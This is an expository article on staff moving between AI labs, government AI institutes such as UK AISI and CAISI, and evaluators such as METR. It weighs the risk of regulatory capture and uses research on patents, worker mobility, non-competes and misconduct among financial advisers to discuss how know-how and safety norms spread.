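# Staff movement between AI labs, government institutes and auditors, and how it spreads safety norms

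## Who moves between AI labs, government institutes and auditors

Some people who work on AI safety have worked both for companies that build AI systems and for bodies that check those companies' work. A researcher may leave a company for the government team that tests its models, and an official may go the other way. They take skills, habits and friendships with them, which may help spread ideas about safe conduct between organisations. These moves may also make the checkers too friendly to the companies they check.

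A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A government institute is a state body that tests advanced AI, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which were originally called an "AI Safety Institute". An auditor is an outside body that checks a lab's models or its safety practices. An auditor that only tests models is called an evaluator.

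A safety norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what a responsible organisation does. One example is that a lab will let outsiders test a model before the public can use it. The UK institute's *Third progress report* (Ian Hogarth, 2024) records a written form of this norm, in which nine leading AI companies agreed at a summit in Britain in November 2023 to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release.

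People who study regulation call the movement of staff between an overseer and the organisations it oversees, in either direction, the revolving door. Their main fear is regulatory capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those organisations instead of the public. One common remedy is a cooling-off period, a waiting time before a person may take a job with the other side or work on matters that concern it. Another is recusal, which means withdrawing from a particular decision because of a conflict of interest. A secondment is a milder kind of move, in which one organisation temporarily lends an employee to another. The employee has a right to return, and so knows from the start who their next employer is likely to be.

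### Who depends on whom

AI labs own the models, so everyone else has to ask them for access. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading systems before and after release and does its own research on how to keep AI under control. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it still relies on companies for unreleased models and for what it describes as privileged access to their development approaches. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, which it says includes shared access to data.

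CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency, and works through signed agreements with AI developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*.

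METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit evaluator that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but the companies give it access to models and a significant amount of free compute to use them. UK AISI is among its funders, and the European AI Office, the EU body for AI policy, pays it for technical assistance. Apollo Research, another evaluator, by contrast argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work, and it wants the field to model itself on larger, older industries.

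In a 2024 interview, Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR's founder Beth Barnes said that evaluators had no right of access. When METR had worked with a lab on an evaluation, it had done so under a non-disclosure agreement and needed permission to publish anything. She said that no one should think of METR as overseeing the labs until some rule or standard gave evaluators proper access and the freedom to report what they found. An evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs even if none of its staff ever worked at one or hopes to. Staff movement may add a risk of capture on top of that dependence.

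The newer bodies have also relied on the labs for staff. In June 2023 the UK department had one AI researcher. The AI Security Institute reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers within a year. According to Hogarth's report, the institute's core performance measure was its team's combined years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. A new organisation can raise that total quickly only by hiring, and many people with such experience worked at labs.

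The British institute says its technical staff come from academic and nonprofit groups as well as industry. Of its two current research directors, one came from Google DeepMind and the other runs a laboratory at Oxford. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes the institute more narrowly as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google".

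### Five careers

Geoffrey Irving is best known for "debate", a proposed way of supervising very capable AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. According to Hogarth, Irving co-led a theorem-proving team at Google Brain, then led safety teams at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before joining UK AISI as a research director. He agreed to the move in December 2023 and started in April 2024. About two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he announced that he would leave for family reasons and start a nonprofit for alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), while remaining an adviser to the institute.

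Jade Leung also moved from a lab to an institute, on the policy side. GovAI's *Jade Leung* describes her as a co-founder of that research centre and a former Governance Lead at OpenAI. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). In October 2023 she became the UK institute's chief technology officer, taking a big pay cut, as TIME's *Jade Leung* reports. From August 2025 she split her time between the institute and Downing Street, where she was the Prime Minister's AI adviser (UK government, 2025). A former lab employee can thus have influence well beyond the institute that first hired her. In September 2026 she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), became the institute's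 vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, Barnes worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, where she checked models for misalignment before release. In the interview with Filan, she said she left OpenAI in summer 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation project later became METR. After leaving, she was still bound by an agreement not to disparage OpenAI or disclose that the agreement existed, although she understood it to leave her free to say things that were true and reasonable. She also still held OpenAI equity that she could not sell at once. She made a binding pledge to give 80% of it to charity, and sold it all in 2023. ARC's early tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took place while she held the equity or close to that time.

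Paul Christiano has worked in all three kinds of organisation. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded ARC, and launched the evaluation project that Barnes came to run. In 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department named him Head of AI Safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, to design and run tests of frontier models (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

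He returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that he would join its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join the company's board, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he would be only a non-voting observer there.

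The notice also described Christiano as a current senior adviser at CAISI who would, in that role, recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. By OpenAI's account, then, he held posts at a lab and a government institute at the same time. The recusal dealt with the conflict but kept him from model evaluation, the work the government had hired him to do. He may have left CAISI since, because in November Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced his work at the US institute as a past job. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices. He also wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify.

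Elizabeth Kelly was an economic policy adviser in the White House (NIST, *Elizabeth Kelly*, 2024) before she became the US institute's first director in February 2024. She left a year later, after the institute had reached agreements under her with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). By December 2025 she was Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, where her job, as she describes it in *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025), consists largely of helping charities use the company's models. Critics of the revolving door worry about officials who deal with a company and later join it, as Kelly did. Her move is not evidence that the prospect of a job affected her decisions, and the institute also reached an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

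| Route | Documented moves | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|
| Lab to lab | Irving: Google Brain to OpenAI to Google DeepMind | Hogarth |
| | Barnes: DeepMind to OpenAI | METR |
| Lab to institute | Irving: Google DeepMind to UK AISI, 2024 | *Reflections on AISI* |
| | Leung: OpenAI to UK AISI, 2023 | GovAI |
| Lab to auditor | Barnes: OpenAI to ARC (later METR), 2022 | Filan |
| Auditor to institute | Christiano: ARC to US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | U.S. Commerce Department |
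| Institute to lab | Kelly: US AI Safety Institute (until 2025) to Anthropic | Kelly |
| Auditor to lab | Christiano: ARC to OpenAI Foundation board, 2026 | OpenAI Foundation |

The last entry fits only loosely, because a board seat is not a staff job and ARC had handed its evaluation work to METR well before Christiano took the seat. All five people were senior and fairly prominent, so their careers are easy to document. There is much less public information about an engineer who spends two years testing models for a government and then joins a lab.

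### What the Revolving Door Project counted

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the American advocacy group Revolving Door Project, listed 98 former senior staff of the Biden administration who had gone to AI firms by 3 August 2026. The group's researchers ran targeted searches for former executive-branch employees who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked career histories against professional biographies and government records. By 12 August the total had passed 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of these people, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

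Those numbers show that AI companies have hired many former officials, but they include little information about safety staff. The group counted chip makers, defence contractors, lobby groups, consultancies and venture capital firms as well as developers of AI models, so fewer than half of the people on the list work at the three companies just named. Most of the people it describes work in policy, national security or government sales. One, for instance, helped to run the federal programme of subsidies for chip factories, and another went from a senior Pentagon post to managing OpenAI's national security partnerships. Kelly seems to meet the criteria, but a junior tester at the same institute would not, even though testers are the people who know how a test is done.

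The count also covers only moves from government to industry, so it excludes Leung, Irving and Barnes, who left labs for oversight bodies. The group did not say how many senior Biden officials there were in all, or how many went into banking, law or universities, so readers can't tell from the list whether AI firms hired an unusual share. The group says it wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of high office, which may explain why it looked only for departures to industry. That aim is no reason to doubt the individual entries, which anyone can check.

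The UK institute's tally has the opposite gap. It measures the experience staff brought with them, but doesn't record which employers they came from or where they went when they left. Calculating a rate of movement would require the job histories of everyone who has worked on a lab's safety team, at an institute or at an auditor, including those who stayed, and neither the tracker nor the tally provides these. The careers in the table show that each route exists, but not how many people take it.

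### What a mover can carry

People who change employers bring know-how with them, much of it unwritten. Barnes told Filan that while collecting data from human participants at OpenAI, she had learned how often people misread a question, so that their answers measure something other than what the researcher intended. Tests of AI models can fail in a similar way. Such know-how is useful to a new employer whatever the employee believes about risk.

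Norms are beliefs about what ought to be done, and people can bring them to a new job without noticing. When Irving left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside an AI company. He changed his mind only after spending time at a different kind of organisation. In *Reflections on AISI* he called his earlier view a bad take, formed with his "AI lab blinders on", and attributed the narrowness of safety work in companies partly to groupthink.

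Contacts differ from both because they connect two organisations for as long as the people stay in touch. They also help recruit more people. Hogarth recalled that a potential recruit in 2023 had doubted whether the government could get someone like Irving. After Irving joined, Hogarth used Irving's name, and those of three colleagues, to invite other researchers to apply.

The hope of a future job can affect how people do their current one. An official who would like to join a lab might go easy on it, or might work harder to look worth hiring. This hope can influence even people who never leave and so don't appear in counts of departures.

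## How a new employee brings know-how, and what gets in the way

Barnes could have put her lesson about misread questions in a memo, but it would have been harder to write down how to notice, in a new batch of answers, that people have misunderstood the question. Management scholars call such unwritten skill tacit knowledge. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) explain in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* that people get it mainly by doing the work, and it is hard to separate from the people who have it. A firm that wants it usually has to hire those people or have its staff train alongside them.

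One of their cases is Samsung's start in memory chips. When Samsung entered the business in 1983, the leading American and Japanese makers it approached refused to license their designs. Micron Technology, then a start-up in financial trouble, agreed, but was very reluctant to reveal know-how that Samsung could use to develop its own chips. Samsung also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired experienced engineers from IBM, Intel and other American firms, many of them Korean. The laboratory mastered Micron's 64K chip within six months of Samsung's announcing its entry. Ten months later it had its own design for the next chip, which got a better rating than the design Micron had licensed. Samsung was also spending heavily on research in Korea and getting help from equipment makers, so we can't tell from this case how much the engineers contributed to its success.

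### Tracing know-how through patents

Economists have looked beyond single cases by searching large sets of records, especially patents, for traces of know-how. An American patent names its inventors and cites the earlier patents it builds on, so a researcher can follow an engineer from one firm to another and check whether the new employer starts to cite the old one more. But patent examiners add citations that the inventors may not have known about, and an engineer who moves but files patents at only one firm seems never to have moved. Citations also track written ideas, so they are at best an indirect sign of unwritten skill. Still, anybody can read a patent, so if a firm uses a rival's published ideas much more after hiring someone who worked on them, reading alone was probably not enough.

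Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, applied the method to important semiconductor patents and to the careers of the engineers who held them. They found that later patents from the same region cited the important ones unusually often only in some regions, above all Silicon Valley. Song and colleagues describe those regions as places where engineers changed firms often but seldom moved away. This pattern fits the idea that engineers carry knowledge with them, but it is weak evidence, because regions where people change jobs often are also likely to have active professional associations and a lot of informal talk, which could also spread knowledge.

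Song and colleagues tested this more directly by following 28 engineers who had filed patents for American chip firms and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. After moving, these engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations. For each cited patent, the researchers picked a control of the same technical class and nearly the same date that the engineer had not cited. The cited patents belonged to the engineers' former employers significantly more often than the controls did. The two rates would have been about equal if the engineers were simply working in fields those employers dominated. The engineers also cited other firms from their old region a little more than expected, but that difference could easily have been chance. The knowledge they took to Asia seems to have come more from their former employers than from the general talk of the region, though 28 people is a small sample.

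### Firms that were already changing direction

A firm's citations to a recruit's old work may rise for reasons that have little to do with the recruit. A firm that has decided to enter a new field will hire people from that field, and it will read the field's patents whether or not a particular candidate takes the job. A similar problem arises with good inventors, because other firms want both to hire them and to use their ideas.

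Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, dealt with part of this objection by comparing citations before and after the move. They took 3,976 patents, each by a single inventor who later changed firms, and paired each with a patent of the same year and technical class whose inventor stayed put. Then they counted how often the firm that hired the mover cited each patent, year by year. Their estimate of the effect of hiring is a difference between two differences:

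(citations to the recruit's patent after the move − before) − (citations to the control patent after the move − before)

The first bracket removes any preference the firm already had for the recruit's work. The second removes any general shift in the firm's interests, which would also raise citations to the control patent. The precaution mattered because hiring firms already cited their future recruits more than the controls before the move.

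After these corrections, a firm's use of a recruit's earlier inventions still rose by about 202%. The absolute change was tiny, with the average rate rising from 0.0140 to 0.0396 citations a year, or about one extra citation from a given firm to a given patent every 39 years. Singh and Agrawal got a similar result when they also matched the patents on earlier citations and the inventor's career. But they say their method doesn't fully establish cause, because a firm might time a hire to coincide with a new interest in the recruit's speciality. Similarly, an AI institute that hires a biosecurity tester from a lab and then runs more biosecurity tests may have hired the tester because it had already decided to run them.

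Singh and Agrawal also checked who in the new firm was using the recruits' old ideas. Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier inventions. Only about a third came from people who had neither made the invention nor worked with the recruit. The researchers had expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues learned, but it stayed high for years. An institute or auditor whose team depends on one former lab employee may therefore lose much of what that person brought when they leave. UK AISI's decision to keep Irving as an adviser may partly offset the loss of Irving's full-time work.

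### Which employers gain most

Some employers learn more from a recruit than others do. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. The hiring firm was more likely to gain knowledge from the engineer's old employer when the hiring firm was less "path dependent", meaning less inclined to build on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core business. A chip maker may therefore learn very little from hiring one more specialist in its main product.

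Patents don't measure whether a firm gets better at its work. To study that, Stoyanov and Zubanov used Danish records that link manufacturing workers to their employers in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012). The data cover 1995 to 2007 and include 668,034 job changers, according to the World Bank's *The impact of hiring workers from more productive firms*. Stoyanov and Zubanov compared each hiring firm's value added per worker with that of the firms its recruits had left, using figures from the year before the hire. They then measured the hiring firm's productivity in the year after.

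Stoyanov and Zubanov found that firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive. For an average firm, the gain was equivalent to 0.35% a year and lasted about four years. Hiring from less productive firms had no effect. Recruits with more education and experience brought larger gains, but medium-skilled recruits brought gains too. The study controlled for up to five years of earlier productivity, so that firms already improving would not distort the result, and used investment as a sign of improvements that managers expected. Managers' private plans could still have affected both hiring and output. It is also unclear from the data whether newcomers taught their colleagues or just did better work themselves in a job that suited them.

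In Denmark, the gain was twice as large when the recruit came from a firm in the same sector, which seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding in the chip industry that distant expertise helps more. The two findings may be compatible, because a sector is a broad category and a recruit from the same one can still know techniques that are new to the firm. Similarly, a Swedish study, *Productivity effects of knowledge transfers through inter-firm labour mobility*, found that firms seem to need some existing knowledge before such recruits raise their productivity. Learning probably works best when the employer knows enough to understand the newcomer but has few fixed habits of its own.

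The UK institute had few fixed habits in 2023 and hardly any knowledge of its own. Hiring several experienced people at about the same time may have solved the lack of knowledge, because each of them had colleagues who could follow the work. A long-established ministry that hired one such person would have more fixed habits and fewer people able to learn from the new employee. No study has measured how much either factor matters at an AI institute.

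### What flows back to the old employer

People who move keep their friends, so knowledge can also flow back to the place they left. In *Gone but not forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) estimated that about 50% more knowledge flows from an inventor to a former location than if the inventor had never lived there. In an earlier version of the study, they found that such ties mattered most between people in different technical fields, who have fewer other ways to learn about each other's work. However, they measured flows to places, so the people who benefit may not work for the inventor's old employer.

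Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, studied 450 moves by inventors among 154 semiconductor firms between 1980 and 1994. They counted how often the firm that lost an inventor went on to cite the firm that hired the inventor. They controlled for hiring in the opposite direction, so that returning employees couldn't explain the result. When the firms were far apart, losing an inventor raised the old employer's citations of the new one by about 25%. When they were in the same metropolitan area, or in the same foreign country, the loss had no significant effect, probably because neighbouring firms already had many ways of hearing about each other.

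The evidence for that contrast is fairly weak. Corredoira and Rosenkopf tried three other statistical models. The overall effect of losing an inventor held up in two, but the difference between near and distant firms was weak or absent in all three. They also can't tell whether the effect comes from former colleagues talking to each other or from the old firm paying more attention to the company its former employee joined.

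If AI works similarly, a lab that loses a tester to an institute might learn how the institute thinks about testing. That could improve the lab's own tests. It could also tell the lab what the institute will look for, which would let the lab prepare a model in advance. UK AISI and Google DeepMind are both in London, where their staff can easily meet anyway, so by Corredoira and Rosenkopf's reasoning one more move between them should add little. A move from San Francisco to London might add more.

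### Non-compete clauses and notice periods

A non-compete clause forbids an employee to work for a rival for some time after leaving. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) studied what happened when Michigan began to enforce such clauses. In 1985 the state's legislature repealed its long-standing ban on enforcing them, apparently by accident, while reforming antitrust law. Michigan's inventors then became less likely to change firms, compared with inventors in states that still refused to enforce the clauses. The drop was sharpest for people whose skills were specific to their employer and for those who specialised in a narrow technical field. Because nobody seems to have planned the change, employers and inventors are unlikely to have prepared for it, so the study is better evidence of cause than most work on job moves.

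Non-compete clauses might restrict specialists in testing AI models for dangerous abilities more than most workers, because their field is narrow. But California refuses to enforce nearly all such clauses, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. English courts enforce reasonable ones. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay.

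A clause of that kind may not stop anyone from joining a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, since neither sells AI models in competition with the lab. It could even make such a job more attractive to someone who cannot join another lab for a year. A long notice period, however, can delay a move to any employer. People serving out their notice at home on full pay, known in Britain as garden leave, are still employees of the lab and normally can't start another job without its consent. When they join the institute months later, some of what they know about the newest models is out of date.

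### Confidentiality agreements

Labs can still try to protect their information when employees leave. A confidentiality agreement forbids a former employee to reveal or use an employer's secrets. Barnes's agreement with OpenAI not to disparage the company was different, because it restricted criticism, which may contain no secret. Corredoira and Rosenkopf point out that engineers can build on what they learned in an earlier job without necessarily breaching confidentiality. In a 1962 passage that Singh and Agrawal quote, the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote of the "enormous difficulties in defining in any sharp way an item of information" and telling it apart from similar ones.

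Auditors also have secrets to keep, which limit what their staff can pass on. As of February 2026, METR sorted information into six levels of confidentiality. It gave each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model could see what it wrote. METR's policy warns staff that even confirming they don't have access to a model can reveal information. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's own methods and test tasks circulate more freely inside the organisation, and it eventually publishes much of that work. An employee who leaves METR for an institute can therefore discuss its testing methods much more freely than its findings about an unreleased model. The restrictions must also slow learning inside METR, because a researcher on one project can't study the transcripts from another.

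Secrecy also makes skilled people harder to find. Wu (2024) found that researchers who had published a new paper moved between firms more than co-workers who had not. Some papers had a matching patent application, which stayed private for 18 months. Their authors were at first less likely to move than other authors, and became more likely to once the application was public. Wu attributes this to the current employer knowing before anyone else how good these people were. A tester whose best work is in a lab's internal reports is in a similar position, and an institute may hear of such a person only through a former colleague. This makes early recruits' contacts more valuable, and may also lead an institute to hire from the same few teams.

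### Pay

Samsung attracted its engineers partly with high pay. Song and colleagues report that Korean firms sometimes paid people recruited in America three or four times what their own chief executives earned. A government can hardly do that. In 2025 the UK institute's job advertisements offered most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including a special allowance on top of the civil service salary. In June of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers went to a few people who build models, and the pay gap for an ordinary safety tester is surely much smaller, but Leung's big pay cut suggests that the gap matters for senior policy staff too.

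Nonprofit auditors aren't bound by civil service pay scales, but they have to raise the money for salaries. METR relies mainly on donations and doesn't take money from AI companies, the richest potential customers for its work. An auditor that charges labs may be able to pay its staff more, but it would then depend on the companies it tests.

Low pay probably affects who comes as well as how many. The people who accept it may care more about public service than their colleagues do, or have already made enough money at a lab. Others may come for a year or two and then go back. Much of a recruit's know-how seems to stay with the recruit, so an institute would lose know-how through short stays even if it could fill every post.

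### A tester moves from a lab to an institute

Suppose a woman has spent three years at an AI lab in London running dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. After serving her notice, she joins the UK institute to do similar work. Her contract with the lab has a confidentiality clause.

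English law lets an employee take her skills to a new job. In the leading case, *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager had left a poultry company and set up a rival business. The Court of Appeal distinguished trade secrets, which a former employee must keep confidential, from the general skill and knowledge that people acquire in one job and may use in the next. UK regulations from 2018 define a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

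The tester is permitted to use much of the knowledge that makes her useful. She knows how to write a task that a model can't pass by guessing. When a model fails, she has a sense of whether it lacks the ability or the software around it has broken. She knows roughly how long it takes to get a model to do its best, and which kinds of outside experts grade consistently. She can also use anything the lab has published about its methods.

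She can't bring the lab's private question sets or its test software, even if she wrote them herself, because work done for an employer normally belongs to the employer. She also can't reveal the scores of unreleased models, their release dates, or weaknesses she found in their safeguards. These limits still apply if she memorised a file instead of copying it. British whistleblowing law voids any clause that would stop her from making a protected disclosure, for example about a danger to people's health or safety. But that protection has conditions, including rules about whom she may tell, and it gives her no general right to use the lab's secrets to improve the institute's tests.

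The hard cases are in between. Suppose her former lab spent six months on a way of testing models that gave worthless results. If she steers the institute away from the same mistake, she may be using ordinary professional judgement or the result of a secret research project. Which it is could depend on how specific her advice is. It is probably safe for her to say that tests of that kind are usually noisy, but not to describe the lab's experiment. This is Arrow's problem again, and a cautious employee will respond by saying less than the law allows.

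The institute can also ask the lab for the specifics. Under an access agreement, the lab can share results and methods that its former employee must keep to herself, and she can help the institute understand them. She will also have a good idea of what to ask for, although a request only an insider could think of might give away a secret. The lab may still refuse, as most chip makers refused Samsung, or supply the documents without much explanation, as Micron did.

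## How a new employee brings norms, good and bad

The tester who moved from a London lab to the UK institute knows how to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. She may also believe that a lab should finish that check before it releases the model, but that belief is separate from her skill. A skilled tester can think that the launch date matters more, and a manager who couldn't run a test can still refuse to launch without one.

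A new employee's confidentiality clause limits what she can say about her old lab's tests, but it doesn't cover her opinion on when a release should wait. In that respect, a norm is easier to bring to a new job than know-how, though it is harder to put to use. She can apply her skills on her first day whether or not her colleagues share them, but a norm of waiting for test results before a release has no effect until other people follow it too, including those who would rather launch.

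### How a norm gets from one organisation to another

A norm passes between organisations in several steps. Someone learns it in one job and still holds it in the next. Her new colleagues listen to her because she is in charge or because they respect her. Then they copy what she does, or somebody makes the norm a written rule.

A new employee won't bring a norm with her if she never believed in it. She may have waited for test results at her old lab only because a rule required it, and thought the rule pointless. If she saw managers set the rule aside before an important launch, she learned that such rules are negotiable.

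Even a sincere belief can fade, because people adjust to what those around them treat as normal, as Irving did at AI companies. A new employee who wants to fit in has a strong reason to adjust.

Even if she keeps the belief, she needs enough standing to influence others. Being good at biosecurity tests gives her a say in how the institute runs them, but much less say in whether a company should delay a product. Colleagues who respect her may copy her habits, but those habits may disappear when the colleagues leave. A written rule lasts longer, though people can treat it as a formality by running the test, filing the result and launching on schedule anyway.

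### Why professions make organisations alike

A norm can reach many organisations at about the same time if they all hire from one profession. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. In the coercive process, organisations respond to pressure from governments or from other organisations they depend on. In the mimetic process, organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful. The normative process works through professions, whose members have had similar training and keep in touch through associations and conferences. Employers then choose among them by similar criteria, so people in comparable posts at different organisations tend to make much the same choices.

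The shared practice doesn't have to work well for this to happen. An organisation may adopt it because respectable organisations have it.

AI safety has no licence or compulsory exam, so it is at most a young profession. But many of its members read the same papers and have worked for the same few employers. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to grow more alike where goals are ambiguous and the technology is poorly understood, and both conditions seem to hold in AI safety. Their theory is hard to test from the outside, because if two labs adopt the same testing policy, the cause could be a shared profession, a government's request or imitation. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know who moved where and what changed afterwards.

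### When the newcomer is in charge

American liberal arts colleges traditionally taught subjects such as history and physics rather than training students for particular jobs. In the 1970s and 1980s, some began to offer professional programmes, which were controversial. Kraatz and Moore (2002), in *Executive migration and institutional change*, found that colleges were more likely to adopt these programmes when their president had recently come from a college that already had them, or from a lower-status college.

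A president who comes from a college with a business programme knows how to run one, so know-how could explain that part of the result. Working at a lower-status college doesn't by itself teach that skill. Presidents from such colleges may have been less attached to the traditional idea of a liberal arts education, which would be a difference in norms.

But trustees choose presidents, and a board that already wants a business programme can hire somebody who has run one. As with firms that learn by hiring, the board may have decided to change direction before it hired the president. Even so, it may have needed such a person to get a reluctant faculty to accept the change.

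Presidents also have powers that few new employees have, but even these are limited. Kelchen (2025) examined whether new college presidents raise revenue, cut spending and improve the overall margin. He found little evidence that they meaningfully improved the finances of public universities, although his results for private institutions were different. A president can push through a new programme, but a public university's income depends heavily on state politicians and student numbers. Similarly, a new head of safety at a lab may be able to introduce a test quite quickly but have much less influence over how fast the company tries to grow.

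### How misconduct spreads between co-workers

Bad norms can spread without anyone in charge wanting them to. After regulators expelled the brokerage Stratton Oakmont for fraud, many of its advisers found jobs at other firms. Some of their new co-workers soon began committing similar frauds, according to Dimmock, Gerken and Graham's 2015 working paper on financial advisers. The industry's regulator places extra requirements on firms that employ many people from disciplined firms.

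A story like that doesn't prove influence, because dishonest people may look for jobs at firms where dishonesty is profitable. The published version, *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), gets round this problem by studying mergers, in which advisers get new colleagues they didn't choose. Suppose one firm acquires another, and both have branches in Atlanta and Boston. The acquired firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, and everyone else has a clean record. After the merger, the acquiring firm's Atlanta advisers work alongside them, while its Boston advisers get new colleagues with clean records. The two groups share an employer both before and after the merger, so if the Atlanta group then commits more misconduct, the new colleagues are a likely cause.

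After a merger, an adviser whose new co-workers had a history of misconduct was 37% more likely to commit misconduct. Only substantiated customer complaints counted as misconduct. In the working paper, which covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011, about 1.8% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger, so a 37% increase means less than one additional offender per hundred advisers.

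As a check, Dimmock and colleagues' working paper also reports results from reassigning advisers at random to branches of the merged firms 5,000 times. The real estimate was more than seven standard deviations above the average of the random ones. To test whether dishonest supervisors were responsible, the researchers left all supervisors out of the sample. The estimate hardly changed, so misconduct seems able to spread without authority. The influence seemed stronger when the newcomers came from the larger of the two branches, so numbers may matter more than authority. It also seemed stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity. The statistical evidence for these last differences is fairly weak.

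It is less clear what the advisers picked up from each other. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have gained know-how about how profitable misconduct is and how to avoid detection. They may also have absorbed norms from a branch's culture, such as a lack of respect for clients. The study can't fully separate know-how from norms.

Good conduct seems to spread less easily. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), an article for managers, estimates that each case of misconduct leads on average to another 0.59 cases among co-workers. It also says that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones, but gives no figure. This would make sense, because an adviser who cheats may earn more at once, while honesty brings no extra commission. A lab employee who skips a safety test also saves time immediately. But a release usually needs several people's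 agreement, and skipping a test may break no law, so we can't infer the size of the effect in AI from its size among advisers.

Honest people may also leave when misconduct at their firm rises. Gelman and Shoham (2026), in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, used records of American advisers from 2004 to 2019 and called advisers honest if they had no disciplinary history. After a firm's misconduct rate rose by one standard deviation, a measure of a typical difference, honest advisers' chance of leaving in the following year rose by about 2.5 percentage points compared with that of dishonest ones. This is 14.6% of the average annual departure rate for all advisers, which is nearly 17%. The honest advisers tended to go to firms with less misconduct. Where more of them left, firms that tolerate misconduct later hired more people with a disciplinary record.

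Gelman and Shoham attribute the departures mainly to the advisers' fear for their reputations, so conscience may have played little part. One reason they give is that honest advisers were more likely to leave when the misconduct was nearby or in the news. Whatever the motive, a firm that lets its standards slip loses some of the people who might have restored them, and those people probably move to firms that need them less.

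Norms can spread between firms even if nobody changes jobs. *The Geography of Financial Misconduct* (Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman, 2014) found that a firm is more prone to misconduct when neighbouring firms have more of it, especially if the firms are of similar size or their chief executives are of similar age. So when an organisation changes after hiring someone, it may have learned from its neighbours rather than from the new employee.

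### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best-known case of a good norm spreading through staff comes from the American nuclear industry. In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) calls what followed a transformation of nuclear safety. Officials told Rees that each utility had operated in isolation before the accident.

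Many of INPO's staff had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who was known for strict training and for holding individuals responsible for mistakes. INPO's first head had commanded the Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. Zack Pate, a later head and also a former submarine commander, wrote in a letter that around 1990, 65 of INPO's roughly 400 employees came from the programme, as did nine of its top 11 executives (Pate, 2015). INPO's inspectors often met people with the same training at the plants, where more than half of the operators in some control rooms had come from the nuclear navy.

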